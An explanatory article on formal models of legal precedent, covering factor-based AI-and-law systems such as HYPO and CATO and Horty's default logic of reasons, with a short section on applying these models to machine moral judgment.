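# Formal Models of Precedent and Reasons as Defaults, and Their Use in Machine Moral Judgment

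## Precedent, factors and reasons that can be outweighed

Formal models of precedent use logic and set theory to describe exactly how past decisions limit the decisions open in a new case. Philosophers, logicians and researchers in artificial intelligence and law built them mainly with courts in mind, because common law countries such as England and the United States treat past judgments as a source of law. Some of the same researchers now propose using the models in machines that must make moral judgments.

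The common law is the part of the law that rests on judges' decisions rather than on statutes. In most common law countries it still includes contract, trusts, personal property and tort (civil wrongs such as negligence), though legislatures have intervened in all of them. Lawyers find out what the law is in these areas by reading reports of old cases. But no two cases have quite the same facts, so it is not obvious what counts as following an earlier decision. Lawyers learn early how to apply earlier decisions to new facts and do so daily, but theorists have found it much harder to state what the technique is.

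### Binding precedent

The doctrine that later courts must stand by earlier decisions is called *stare decisis*. Grant Lamond's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, explains its force by distinguishing two kinds of authority. A decision has theoretical authority when the circumstances behind it, such as able judges and full argument, are good grounds for believing it correct. It has practical authority when it partly makes the law what it is. Common law precedents have a strong form of practical authority, because a later court must follow a binding decision even if its judges think it was wrongly decided. In France, by contrast, the official view is that only the legislature makes law, although French lawyers cite a vast body of cases on the five short articles of the civil code that govern civil wrongs.

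The English doctrine was not always so strict. In his lecture *Precedent in English Law*, the UK Supreme Court judge Lord Leggatt (2024) cites a 1672 case in which Chief Justice Vaughan held that a judge who thinks an earlier judgment mistaken ought not to repeat it, because wronging one person is no reason to wrong another. By 1898 the House of Lords, then the highest court, had confirmed that it could not depart even from its own decisions. Lord Halsbury conceded that this might cause hardship in individual cases, but thought it better than the "disastrous inconvenience" of letting parties reargue every question. The House kept this rule until 1966. Today higher courts' decisions bind lower courts, and most appeal courts also follow their own earlier decisions, with a limited power to depart from them.

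The binding part of a judgment is its *ratio decidendi*, or ratio, which is the ground of the decision and the proposition of law for which the case is an authority. The judge's other remarks, called *obiter dicta*, do not bind. Lamond's encyclopedia entry illustrates this with a dispute over a trust. A trustee, who holds property for someone else's benefit, wrongly gives it away, and the beneficiary sues the recipient to recover it. Three factors favour the beneficiary, namely that the recipient received trust property, the transfer was a breach of trust, and the recipient paid nothing. Three others favour the recipient, namely that the trustee had good title to the property, the trustee had the legal power to transfer it, and the recipient acted in good faith. Suppose the court orders the recipient to return the property. The ratio is the ground it gives for that order, that someone who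 receives trust property in breach of trust without paying for it must restore it.

Judges rarely write out the ratio in a fixed form, and even when they do, their exact words do not bind later courts. Readers have to construct it from the whole judgment, and they can disagree about how general it is. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The court held that the manufacturer could be liable to her although she had no contract with it. The ratio might concern drinks, things people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless.

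A later court can depart from a precedent by overruling it or by distinguishing it. A court overrules a precedent when it removes its binding force because it was wrong, and only some courts have that power. A court distinguishes a precedent when it declines to follow it because of a relevant difference between the two cases, but leaves it standing. Every court may do this, including courts far below the one that set the precedent, so a court's duty is either to follow a binding precedent or to distinguish it. Suppose a second recipient of trust property has also paid nothing, but has relied on the gift by using the property as security for a loan. The case falls within the ratio of the first, yet the court may let this recipient keep the property. Its decision must meet two formal conditions. Its own ratio must keep the elements of the old one and add something to them (here, the reliance),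 and the narrower ruling must still support the result of the first case.

Judges can stretch this freedom a long way. Lord Denning described a House of Lords decision he disliked as a decision on the facts of one paint shop, binding only if another such paint shop turned up. Leggatt gives this as an extreme example of distinguishing, which is a puzzle for a theory of precedent because a later case always differs from the earlier one in some respect. If any difference justified distinguishing a precedent, precedents would bind nobody, but if none did, courts could not respond to circumstances that earlier judges had never met. John Horty, a philosopher and logician at the University of Maryland, takes up this problem in the introduction to his book *The Logic of Precedent*. He says that a theory of precedent should identify the mechanism by which past cases constrain later decisions, and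 explain how the common law balances that constraint against the freedom of later courts to develop the law.

### Rules, stronger cases or weighed reasons

Larry Alexander, a legal theorist at the University of San Diego, holds that a court deciding a case also makes a rule, which governs every later case that meets its conditions unless a court with the necessary authority overrules it. On this view, the recipient who borrowed against the trust property must give it back, because the rule has no exception for loans. *Judges as Rulemakers* (Alexander and Sherwin, 2004) defends the model against compromises in which judges reason from the results of past cases or from principles behind them. *Precedential Constraint, its Scope and Strength* (Alexander, 2011) compares three models of precedent and finds only one both constraining and coherent. The rule model lets people know in advance where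 they stand, but Alexander and Sherwin themselves acknowledge that it seems resistant to change, and it is also hard to reconcile with the practice of distinguishing. Some other rule theorists, including Joseph Raz, give later courts a power to narrow the rule. This makes the model consistent with distinguishing, but Lamond and Leggatt both object that it is unclear why a lower court should be able to rewrite a higher court's rule in just this limited way.

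Another approach ignores the court's stated ground and looks only at the result. A precedent then binds only in cases at least as strong for the side that won. This is *a fortiori* reasoning, from a weaker case to a stronger one. If the beneficiary won against a recipient who acted in good faith, she must also win against one who knew of the breach, other things being equal. But if the new recipient has borrowed against the property, he has a point in his favour that the first recipient lacked, so the court is free to decide either way. This approach easily explains how courts can distinguish a precedent. However, it means that precedents do not bind very often, because the side that lost last time can usually find a new factor in its favour. It also gives no role to the ratio, which lawyers take to be the binding part.

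In *Do Precedents Create Rules?*, Lamond (2005) proposed that a precedent settles how the reasons weighed against each other in one set of circumstances. Later courts must treat the earlier case as correctly decided on its facts. The ratio identifies the features that were reason enough for the result in that context, but it does not fix in advance what to do when the facts differ. In the trust case, a later court cannot distinguish the precedent by pointing to the recipient's good faith, because the first court judged that the beneficiary's reasons outweighed everything on the other side, including good faith. The later court can point to the loan, which no court has yet weighed, and then assess the merits itself without guessing what the earlier judges would have decided.

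A judge who thinks a precedent was wrong can always find some difference between the two cases, but on Lamond's account that difference justifies a departure only if it makes a better case against the earlier outcome than the earlier facts did on their own. If the first dispute was about shares and this one is about land, and land raises no special considerations in this context, the court has to follow the precedent. That seems right, but it assumes that judges can compare the strength of reasons in this way, and Alexander has argued that in general they cannot. The formal models are interesting largely because of this problem. Horty's reason model, which develops Lamond's proposal, treats past decisions as a ranking of reasons that later decisions must respect, so we can at least state precisely which comparisons a court has already made.

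How judges argue does not settle which account is right. Leggatt thinks that English lawyers get by with two approaches that do not fit together, one giving priority to what earlier judges wrote and the other to what they did. He has sympathy for an older idea, which Lord Mansfield held in the eighteenth century and Ronald Dworkin revived in the twentieth, that cases matter for their underlying principles.

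### Factors, cases and case bases

Comparing the strength of two cases, or how two courts weighed the same reasons, requires a common way to describe cases. The formal models describe cases by their factors. A factor is a legally or morally relevant fact pattern that favours one side of a question, and its polarity is the side it favours. In the trust dispute, the absence of payment is a factor for the beneficiary and good faith is a factor for the recipient.

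Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (2022) gives compact definitions. Each of the two sides has its own set of factors. A fact situation X is any set of factors, usually a mixture from both sides. A reason for a side is a set of factors that all favour that side, and it holds in X when every factor in it belongs to X. A rule has the form U → s, where U is a reason that, when it holds, counts in favour of deciding for side s. A case is a triple ⟨X, r, s⟩ of a fact situation X, a rule r and an outcome s, in which the premise of r holds in X and the conclusion of r is s. The rule represents the ratio, and a model based only on results can omit it. A case base is a set of cases, the past decisions that constrain the next one.

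Describing a case as a set of factors leaves out a great deal. A factor is either present or absent, and it favours the same side wherever it occurs. Someone must also establish which factors a situation contains before the model can be applied. But this simplification turns questions about what a precedent requires into questions about sets, which a person or a computer can check.

A household example is small enough to write out in full. A childminder has to decide whether a child may watch television late. Four factors matter:

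- f1: the child has done the homework (favours allowing it)
- f2: the child has done the chores (favours allowing it)
- g1: it is a school night (favours refusing)
- g2: the child has behaved rudely (favours refusing)

On the first evening f1, f2 and g1 hold, and the childminder allows the television because the homework is done. As a triple, this case is ⟨{f1, f2, g1}, {f1} → allow, allow⟩. The fact situation includes f2 because the chores were done too, but the rule omits it because the childminder did not base the decision on them. The school night, g1, counted against permission but was outweighed.

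The arrow in such a rule cannot be the "if … then" of deductive logic, because deductive logic is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. If all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, then Socrates is mortal, whatever else one learns about him. Reasoning from cases is not monotonic. The facts of the first trust case supported returning the property. Once the loan is added, a court may reach the opposite conclusion even though all the earlier facts are still true. The recipient still paid nothing, and that still counts for the beneficiary, but it can now be outweighed.

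No one could foresee every exception to the rule that whoever receives trust property in this way must return it, so deduction can't be rescued by writing the exceptions into the rule. Having borrowed against the property is only one of them. Aristotle made much the same point about legislation in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he argued that law has to speak in general terms even about matters on which no general statement is quite correct. A logic for this kind of reasoning therefore has to let conclusions lapse when new facts come in. Logicians call such a logic nonmonotonic, and they call a rule defeasible if it supports its conclusion only so long as nothing defeats it. Default logic, which Horty uses, is one system for reasoning with defeasible rules. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues 2023), a report on a research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany,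 describes it as a widely held view that norms in general, not only those in case law, are defeasible and come with exceptions and priorities.

### Precedent outside the courts

Horty (2025) claims that a model of courts also applies to people who are not judges, such as childminders. In the introduction to *The Logic of Precedent*, he argues that reasoning under the constraint of past decisions is not a special skill of lawyers. People do it whenever they work out small systems of norms among themselves or settle case by case what falls under a loose word such as "vehicle". In his example, two parents, Jack and Jo, have a nine-year-old daughter, Emma, and Jo lets her stay up to watch television because she is nine. The next day Max, who is twelve, asks for the same and appeals to the decision about Emma. Jack refuses, distinguishing the precedent on the ground that Max, unlike Emma, has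 not finished his homework.

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Lamond describes everyday life differently. Individuals, he writes, do not normally regard a past decision of their own as a commitment to decide the same way again. If they come to doubt it, they simply reconsider the matter. Institutions behave differently, as do what he calls quasi-institutional practices. The parents in Horty's example arguably belong in that last group, since Horty stipulates that they have agreed to respect each other's decisions about the children. Horty's claim is thus most convincing where several people share authority and want their decisions to be consistent, and much less convincing for a person deciding alone. His justification fits this reading, since he defends precedent as one sensible way to combine the values of different individuals into a shared ranking of reasons, on which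 they can base decisions that affect the whole group.

A machine that makes decisions on behalf of many people is in a similar position, and Ilaria Canavotto, Horty and Eric Pacuit have proposed treating it that way. In a talk that Ciabattoni and colleagues summarise, Canavotto described an approach to machine ethics modelled on the common law, with a robot childminder as a possible application. Nobody would have to write a complete moral code for the robot beforehand, because its norms would develop gradually from different people's decisions in particular circumstances. Whether a machine could reason like this depends partly on whether the logic lets decided cases constrain the robot enough to guide it, without forcing verdicts that the people who decided them would reject. It also depends on whether the robot can recognise rudeness, which it must do before it can weigh it, and on whether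 parents can check its decisions against the cases they supplied.

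## Legal systems that argue from factors: HYPO, CATO and their successors

Most formal work on factors goes back to HYPO, a program that Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built at the University of Massachusetts in the 1980s to help lawyers argue from precedent. In the 1990s Ashley and his doctoral student Vincent Aleven developed a successor, CATO, to teach law students how to distinguish cases. Both programs dealt with American trade secret law, as have many later systems.

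In a trade secret dispute, the plaintiff has to show that its business information was valuable, that it made reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, and that the defendant used the information in breach of confidence or got it by improper means, such as bribery. Defendants usually reply that they could have found the information elsewhere or that they developed their product independently. No statute specifies exactly how much effort is reasonable, so lawyers argue the point by comparing the dispute with decided cases.

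### HYPO and the three-step argument

*Modelling Legal Argument* (Ashley 1988) describes HYPO as containing 30 real and hypothetical cases and 13 dimensions. A dimension is a relevant aspect of a case that takes ordered values. One dimension records how many outsiders the plaintiff told about the secret, on a scale from zero to ten million, and a higher number weakens the plaintiff's position. Another lists the plaintiff's security measures. Ashley included a dimension only if at least one court had treated it as important, deciding a case either because of it or in spite of it.

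HYPO first identifies which dimensions apply to a new dispute and which are near misses, meaning they would apply if the dispute had some further fact. It then retrieves the cases that share any of these dimensions and ranks them by which ones they share. Let D be the set of dimensions that apply to the new dispute, and let A and B be the sets that apply to two precedents. The first precedent is more "on point" than the second if B ∩ D is a proper subset of A ∩ D. Because HYPO compares the sets' members rather than their sizes, it leaves two precedents unranked if each shares a dimension with the dispute that the other lacks. Each precedent then provides a different line of argument.

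The argument has three steps, which researchers call plies. One side cites a precedent it wants the court to follow. The other side distinguishes that precedent or cites a counterexample, meaning a comparable case with the opposite outcome. The first side then rebuts the reply.

*Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) works through an example from a real case, in which Crown Industries complained that Kawneer had copied its power pack for automatic doors. Crown had itself disclosed information about the device to a few outsiders. Arguing for Kawneer, HYPO cites *Midland-Ross* and *Yokana*, in which plaintiffs who had disclosed their secrets lost. Arguing for Crown, it responds that the plaintiff in *Midland-Ross* had told 100 outsiders, and that the plaintiff in *Data General* won despite telling 6,000. It then responds for Kawneer that the outsiders in *Data General* had agreed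 to keep the secret, whereas Crown's had not.

HYPO can then change the facts and run the argument again. If Crown's outsiders had also promised confidentiality, *Data General* would share two dimensions with the dispute and *Midland-Ross* only one. Crown would have the more on-point precedent, so a lawyer can see that it is worth finding out what the outsiders agreed to.

The judge in the real Crown case also relied on *Midland-Ross*, which is some evidence that HYPO finds the precedents that matter to courts, but not that it can determine who should win. Ashley gave HYPO criteria for comparing arguments. For instance, a point is stronger if the other side cannot answer it with a more on-point precedent. But he thought these criteria were too weak to determine the winner of a case, and that probably no criteria would be strong enough.

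Ashley argues against using general legal principles to decide which similarities matter most, because the party who stands to lose will dispute what the principle is and whether it applies. The other party will then have to cite cases in which courts applied it and show that those cases resemble the present one, which again raises the question of which similarities matter most. HYPO therefore starts from facts that past courts treated as important. This is a reasonable place to stop the regress, although it leaves open how much weight each fact should have.

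### CATO's factors and their hierarchy

CATO replaced HYPO's scales with factors that are simply present or absent. It has 26 of them, 13 for each side, numbered F1 to F27 with F9 left vacant. The catalogue has outlived the program, and researchers still use it, most recently to study language models. The short descriptions below follow Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*

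| Favours the plaintiff | Favours the defendant |
|---|---|
| F2: defendant paid plaintiff's employee to defect with information | F1: plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations with defendant |
| F4: defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement | F3: defendant's employee was sole developer of plaintiff's product |
| F6: plaintiff took security measures | F5: agreement did not specify what was confidential |
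| F7: plaintiff's former employee brought development materials | F10: plaintiff disclosed the information to outsiders |
| F8: access to the information saved defendant time or money | F11: information concerns customers and suppliers |
| F12: disclosures to outsiders carried restrictions | F16: reverse engineering could reveal the information |
| F13: parties had a non-competition agreement | F17: defendant developed its product independently |
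| F14: defendant used materials under confidentiality restrictions | F19: plaintiff took no security measures |
| F15: plaintiff was the product's only manufacturer | F20: competitors knew the information |
| F18: the two products were identical | F23: plaintiff waived confidentiality |
| F21: defendant knew the information was confidential | F24: information was available from public sources |
| F22: defendant used invasive techniques | F25: defendant did reverse-engineer the information |
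| F26: defendant obtained the information by deception | F27: plaintiff disclosed the information in a public forum |

Some factors differ only slightly. F16 applies if someone could discover the secret by taking the product apart, and F25 applies only if the defendant actually did so. The absence of a factor does not normally help the other side. Security measures are the exception, so CATO has a factor for each side, F6 and F19. Bench-Capon (2021) notes in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* that a case may still contain neither if the plaintiff took some precautions but not enough to count in its favour.

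Aleven arranged the factors in a hierarchy. The issues that the parties contest, such as whether the plaintiff kept the information secret, are at the top. Abstract factors, which stand for more general concerns, are in the middle, and the 26 factors are at the bottom. CATO uses the hierarchy to argue about whether a distinction matters. A side can downplay a distinction by finding another factor that substitutes for a missing one or cancels an additional one. The two factors must share an ancestor in the hierarchy, and a closer ancestor makes the reply more persuasive.

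Two real cases show how this works. *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* concerned the recipe for a drink, Lynchburg Lemonade. In *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, Bench-Capon (2023) compares it with *MBL v. Diekman* on a single issue, whether the information was valuable. On that issue *Mason* contains F6 and F16, and the plaintiff won. *MBL* contains F6 and F20. With *Mason* as the precedent and *MBL* as the new case, the argument runs as follows:

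1. The plaintiff cites *Mason*, because both plaintiffs took security measures (F6) and Mason won.
2. The defendant distinguishes it, because competitors already knew MBL's information (F20) and did not know Mason's.
3. The plaintiff downplays the difference. Mason's information was obtainable too, by reverse engineering (F16), and the security measures were enough to counter that.

The third step treats F16 as a substitute for F20, since both concern the availability of the information. The defendant would rather emphasise the distinction by tying it to a broader contrast, such as that MBL's information was available to outsiders and Mason's was not. But CATO's algorithms block an interpretation that other factors strongly contradict (Ashley and Aleven 1997, *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases*), and F16 counts against this one.

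MBL still lost. Bench-Capon finds this reasonable because security measures are of little use once competitors know the secret, though they may well outweigh the mere possibility of reverse engineering, which takes time and money. CATO supplies the plaintiff's reply as a legitimate move but leaves the comparison to the user, who acts as judge and decides whether the reply succeeds.

The hierarchy at least filters out replies that don't address an objection. Bench-Capon discusses an invented dispute in which the defendant bribed an employee (F2), while the defendant in the precedent used deception (F26). If the defendant objects that the new case involved no deception, the plaintiff can answer that bribery is also an improper means. The plaintiff could instead point out that the information in the precedent was available from public sources (F24), which made that case weaker in another respect.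 This reply is formally possible, but it concerns the secrecy of the information, while the objection was about how the defendant got it.

CATO's developers had its answers graded blind alongside those of law students. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Evaluating a learning environment for case-based argumentation skills*, CATO was among the best in the class on the test of argument skills, which it was meant to teach, but below average at writing legal memos.

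### Predicting outcomes and appealing to values

Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley went on to build IBP (Issue-Based Prediction), which does commit itself to an outcome. IBP joins the issues together by ordinary logic and uses factors and precedents only to settle each issue. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2022), in *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning*, set out the logical part. In symbols, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the plaintiff wins if

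(valuable ∧ secrecy maintained) ∧ ((used ∧ confidential relationship) ∨ improper means).

If the factors on an issue conflict, IBP looks at how past cases resolved the conflict. It also treats some factors as "knockouts", which normally decide an issue whatever factors favor the other side. For example, a plaintiff who has waived confidentiality (F23) loses the issue of confidential relationship even if the defendant had signed a nondisclosure agreement (F4).

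Dividing a case by issue makes more precedents usable. In the bribery dispute, the plaintiff can cite *Mason* to show that information may be valuable even though reverse engineering could reveal it. If a program compared only whole cases, the defendant could reply that *Mason* involved a breach of confidence and no bribery, even though that difference has nothing to do with the value of the information.

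Brüninghaus and Ashley tested IBP on a collection of historic cases. It predicted their outcomes better than standard machine-learning methods did, and better than it could using only its model of the issues or only the cases. So the model and the cases both contributed to its accuracy. But even a very accurate prediction shows only what a court is likely to do. A court might have been free to decide the other way, and we can't learn from IBP's success rate when that was so.

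Other researchers ask why one factor should outweigh another. In *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values*, Bench-Capon and Sartor (2003) object that programs like HYPO identify differences between cases without justifying any view of which differences matter. They suggest that a factor favours a side because deciding for that side promotes some social value. On their account, a decision reveals a preference between factors, which in turn reflects a preference between values.

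Their examples are old cases about people who interrupted someone else's hunt. In *Keeble v Hickeringill*, the plaintiff made his living by luring ducks to his own pond, and the defendant scared them away with guns. The plaintiff won although he had not yet caught the ducks. On Bench-Capon and Sartor's analysis, his livelihood promotes productivity and his ownership of the land promotes the enjoyment of property. Requiring possession makes the law clear and so discourages litigation. The decision thus ranks productivity and property together above reducing litigation.

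In *Young v Hitchens*, a fisherman was closing his nets when a rival sped into the gap and took the fish. Both men were earning a living, but the plaintiff was not on his own land and did not yet possess the fish. A decision for the plaintiff would promote only productivity, whereas a decision for the defendant, who won, would promote productivity and also reduce litigation.

This gives a judge a way to justify choosing between precedents that point in different directions. However, someone has to assign a value to each factor, and the same decisions can support several theories of what the law is meant to promote. Bench-Capon and Sartor accept this and treat legal argument as a contest between such theories. Matthias Grabmair later combined the two approaches in VJAP (Value Judgement-based Argumentative Prediction), which keeps IBP's structure of issues but uses value judgements to justify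 the preferences between factors.

### Precedents as priorities between rules

The step that mattered most for later logical work came from Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor in 1998. They represented a precedent as two conflicting rules and a priority between them. Take all the factors for the plaintiff as the premise of one rule and all the factors for the defendant as the premise of the other. Both rules apply to the facts, and the outcome shows which of them was stronger. On Bench-Capon's analysis of the whole of *Mason*, the rules are

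- {F6, F15, F21} → plaintiff
- {F1, F16} → defendant

and the decision gives the first priority over the second. The rules have to be defeasible, since otherwise the facts of *Mason* would prove both that the plaintiff should win and that it should lose.

With this representation we can collect the decisions of different courts and check whether they are consistent. On the issue of value, *Mason* ranks F6 above F16, and *MBL* ranks F20 above F6. Both plaintiffs had taken security measures (F6), and the plaintiff won in *Mason* but lost in *MBL*. The two rankings are still consistent.

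HYPO and CATO generate the debate that two good lawyers might have, arguing for both sides even if one has no real chance. Prakken points out in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* that the original work on both programs did not address when a body of precedents forces a decision, which a judge has to ask. Horty took up that problem in 2011, using Prakken and Sartor's way of representing cases.

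Ranking precedents by shared factors does not show whether a precedent settles a new case, because, as Prakken notes, it disregards which side a factor favours. Suppose that a new case contains F6, F15 and F16, and that the plaintiff won two earlier cases, one containing F6, F15, F16 and F21 and the other only F6 and F16. The first is more on point because it shares three factors with the new case, while the second shares only two. But the defendant can distinguish the first, because the earlier defendant knew that the information was confidential (F21) and this one did not. The defendant cannot distinguish the second in this way. The new plaintiff took security measures (F6), as the earlier one did, has the further advantage of being the product's only manufacturer (F15), and faces no additional factor favouring the defendant, so if the earlier plaintiff's case was strong enough to win,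 this one must be too.

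## Reasons as default rules

When two defeasible rules apply to the same facts and support opposite results, we need a definition of what they jointly support. In an old case the court's decision shows which rule was stronger, but a new case has not been decided yet. In *Reasons as Defaults*, Horty (2012) bases a definition on default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980. He uses the definition to explain how reasons in general support actions and beliefs.

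Nair and Horty (2014) argue in *The Logic of Reasons* that a theory of reasons needs more than weights. Many moral philosophers would say that default rules are unnecessary, because reasons have weights and the heavier side wins. Nair and Horty agree that weighing works for simple conflicts, such as whether to keep a lunch appointment or save a friend drowning in a canal. But we only have to weigh two options if we cannot do both, and we may need further reasons to work out whether we can. Some reasons also defeat others without supporting the opposite conclusion. Suppose Eric says that Tweety is a bird, and Rachael says that Eric can't tell birds from other objects. Eric's word is then no longer a reason to think that Tweety is a bird, but Rachael hasn't given us a reason to think that he isn't.

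### Default theories and stable scenarios

These definitions follow Horty's slides *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*. A default theory ⟨W, D, <⟩ consists of a set W of facts, a set D of default rules and a priority ordering < on those rules. A default δ has the form X → Y, where X is its premise and Y its conclusion. δ′ is stronger than δ when δ < δ′. The ordering is transitive and no default is stronger than itself, but some pairs of defaults may be unranked.

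A scenario S is any subset of D, that is, a choice of defaults to rely on. Relative to a scenario S, a default is:

- **triggered** if W and the conclusions of S together entail its premise;
- **conflicted** if W and the conclusions of S together entail the negation of its conclusion;
- **defeated** if some triggered default is stronger and has a conclusion that contradicts its own;
- **binding** if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

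A scenario is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding relative to it. Someone who relies on a stable scenario therefore has no grounds, given what she accepts, for adding or dropping a default. She ends up accepting everything that follows logically from W and the scenario's conclusions, and this set is called an extension.

On this theory, a reason is the premise of a triggered default. If a triggered default is defeated, its premise is still a reason.

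The childminder's decision is small enough to check completely. Let W contain f1 (the child has done the homework) and g1 (it is a school night), and let A stand for allowing the television. The defaults are

- δ1: f1 → A
- δ2: g1 → ¬A

Both premises are facts, so both defaults are triggered in every scenario. The four scenarios need to be tested twice, first with the homework default ranked above the school-night default and then with no ranking.

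| Scenario | Binding defaults if δ2 < δ1 | Binding defaults with no priority |
|---|---|---|
| empty | δ1 | δ1, δ2 |
| {δ1} | δ1 | δ1 |
| {δ2} | none | δ2 |
| {δ1, δ2} | none | none |

With the priority, δ1 defeats δ2 in every row. Only {δ1} matches its own set of binding defaults, so the childminder allows the television. Without the priority, neither default defeats the other, but accepting either one's conclusion brings it into conflict with the other default. Both {δ1} and {δ2} are therefore stable, and they support opposite decisions. The scenario {δ1, δ2} fails in both columns, because its conclusions contradict each other and so conflict with both defaults.

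Stability is not sufficient for a good scenario. If A → A is the only default and there are no facts, it forms a stable scenario in which A supports itself, so Horty also requires that the conclusions be grounded in W. Some theories have no stable scenario. Suppose one default supports A outright, and a stronger default supports ¬A whenever A is accepted. Accepting A triggers the stronger default, which defeats the one that led to A, but without A the stronger default is not triggered, so nothing defeats the default for A. One can ban such cycles or revise the definition, but Horty is also willing to accept them.

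### What one ought to do when reasons conflict

The priority may be missing because the two reasons are equally strong. Nair and Horty imagine a man who has promised a private dinner on the same evening to each of two identical twins, who would be equally disappointed if he cancelled. The priority may also be missing because the reasons are incomparable. Their example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, torn during the Second World War between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. The theory treats both cases alike and produces more than one stable scenario in each.

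Thomason's (2012) review of *Reasons as Defaults* explains the two accounts of "ought" that Horty bases on stable scenarios. On the conflict account, as we can call it, someone ought to do whatever at least one stable scenario supports. If the homework and the school night are unranked, the childminder ought to allow the television and also ought to refuse it. On the agreement account, someone ought to do only what every stable scenario supports, so the childminder has neither obligation. The man who promised to dine with each twin ought to keep both promises on the conflict account. On the agreement account, he ought to dine with one or the other, because every stable scenario includes dinner with one of them.

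Many philosophers reject conflicting obligations because such conflicts seem to lead to absurd results. Nair and Horty set out the usual argument. Suppose a woman ought to meet Sam for a drink and also ought not to. If she ought to meet him, she ought to do anything that meeting him entails, so she ought to meet Sam or throw him into a canal. This obligation is consistent with her obligation not to meet him. If consistent obligations always combine into one, she ought to satisfy both. Satisfying both entails throwing Sam into a canal, so she ought to throw him into a canal.

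Default logic blocks this argument. "Meet Sam or throw him into a canal" belongs to the extension in which she meets him, and "do not meet Sam" belongs to the other, so on the conflict account they never combine. Obligations that do not compete still combine. In another of Nair and Horty's examples, the law requires Smith to join the military or perform alternative service, and her religion forbids her to join the military. Both defaults belong to the same stable scenario, so she ought to perform alternative service. This is an advantage over simply banning conflicts, and Thomason thinks Horty shows convincingly that the arguments against moral conflicts fail.

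The agreement account has a different problem because scenarios can agree on a conclusion for incompatible reasons. Horty imagines a yacht buyer who should put down a large deposit only if he will inherit half a million dollars, which each of his parents has. His brother says that he himself will inherit their father's money and the buyer will inherit their mother's. His sister says that she will inherit their mother's money and the buyer will inherit their father's. Both siblings are normally reliable. The buyer will inherit half a million dollars if either sibling is right, so the agreement account supports paying the deposit. But their claims conflict, so at least one sibling is wrong, and perhaps both are.

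Horty calls conclusions of this sort floating, and he does not think we should always reject them. Both dinner promises are genuine, so the man can safely conclude that he owes somebody a dinner, whereas both siblings' statements may be false. Horty leaves open how to distinguish such cases in general. Prakken replies in *Intuitions and the modelling of defeasible reasoning* that one counterexample need not discredit a pattern of default reasoning, because such patterns are closer to heuristics than to laws of logic. He points out that a judge who hears two conflicting witnesses would ask them more questions before concluding anything.

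Neither account determines which scenario an agent should act on, though the childminder has to either turn the television on or leave it off. Thomason notes that intentions have to be specific, and that what several plans have in common is unlikely to be a coherent plan.

### Arguing about priorities

Priorities among defaults have several sources. Nair and Horty mention specificity (information about penguins takes precedence over information about birds), reliability (a meteorologist's forecast over a passer-by's) and authority (a colonel's order over a major's). People also argue about which reasons should count for more, and Horty's theory can represent those arguments as further defaults.

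To do this, he allows statements such as δ2 < δ1 to appear in W and in the conclusions of defaults. Suppose the child's parents disagree about the television:

- δ3: the mother says homework matters more → δ2 < δ1
- δ4: the father says school nights matter more → δ1 < δ2
- δ5: the parents have agreed that the mother decides about school → δ4 < δ3

The defaults are supposed to establish the priorities that determine which defaults prevail. Horty avoids circularity by testing each scenario against its own priorities. One works out which priorities follow from W and the scenario's conclusions, then checks whether the scenario is stable under them. Here only {δ1, δ3, δ5} is stable, so the childminder allows the television. Without δ5, the scenarios {δ1, δ3} and {δ2, δ4} would both be stable, and the parents' disagreement would again leave the childminder with two possible decisions.

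### Reasons to disregard other reasons

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, argued that some reasons exclude other reasons from consideration instead of competing with them. In his example, Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school. The school offers an excellent education, but the fees are high, and Colin worries that his choice would undermine public education. He has also promised his wife to consider only their son's interests when deciding about his schooling. Raz holds that the promise is a second-order reason, meaning a reason about other reasons, and not a reason for or against the school. It requires Colin to disregard reasons that don't concern his son's interests, however strong they are. Raz calls such second-order reasons exclusionary.

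Horty represents exclusion with a predicate, Out. If W and the conclusions of a scenario entail Out(δ), then δ is excluded and cannot be triggered in that scenario. In a simplified version of Colin's problem the defaults are

- δ1: the school provides a good education → send the son
- δ2: sending him would undermine public education → do not send him
- δ3: δ2 does not concern the son's welfare → Out(δ2)

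The only stable scenario is {δ1, δ3}, so Colin sends his son to the school. This holds even if δ2 is stronger than δ1, because δ2 is not triggered and an untriggered default cannot defeat another default.

The same device applies to evidence. If an object looks red, that is a reason to think it is red, but not for someone who has taken a drug that makes everything look red. The philosopher John Pollock called this undercutting and treated it as a separate kind of defeat. Horty explains it using only ordinary defeat and the changed definition of triggering. He can also stack exclusions. If the person then takes an antidote, that excludes the default that excluded the visual evidence, so the object's appearance counts as a reason again.

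Several philosophers have suggested that exclusion is just an extreme loss of weight. Horty once modelled it as lowering a default's priority below a threshold, but he came to think this was wrong because any weaker default would then fall below the threshold too. Suppose a captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders her not to, and a colonel orders her to ignore the major. She should obey the captain, although his order is weaker than the one she must ignore. A defender of the weight view could reply that the colonel's order ranks the major's order below the captain's. That gives the right answer but abandons the fixed ranking of officers that the example starts with.

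In other situations, weaker reasons should be excluded as well. If a mathematician is too unreliable for us to trust her proof, we should not rely on an even less reliable colleague. Horty handles this by adding a statement to W that any default weaker than an excluded one is also excluded. Being able to choose whether to add this statement is convenient, but someone has to know which kind of situation it is.

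### Whether an excluded reason is still a reason

Aleks Knoks, a philosopher at the University of Luxembourg, objects that Horty's model treats excluded reasons as cancelled. In a talk that Ciabattoni and colleagues summarise, he argues that these reasons remain valid and help determine what someone ought to do, in a distinct sense of "ought".

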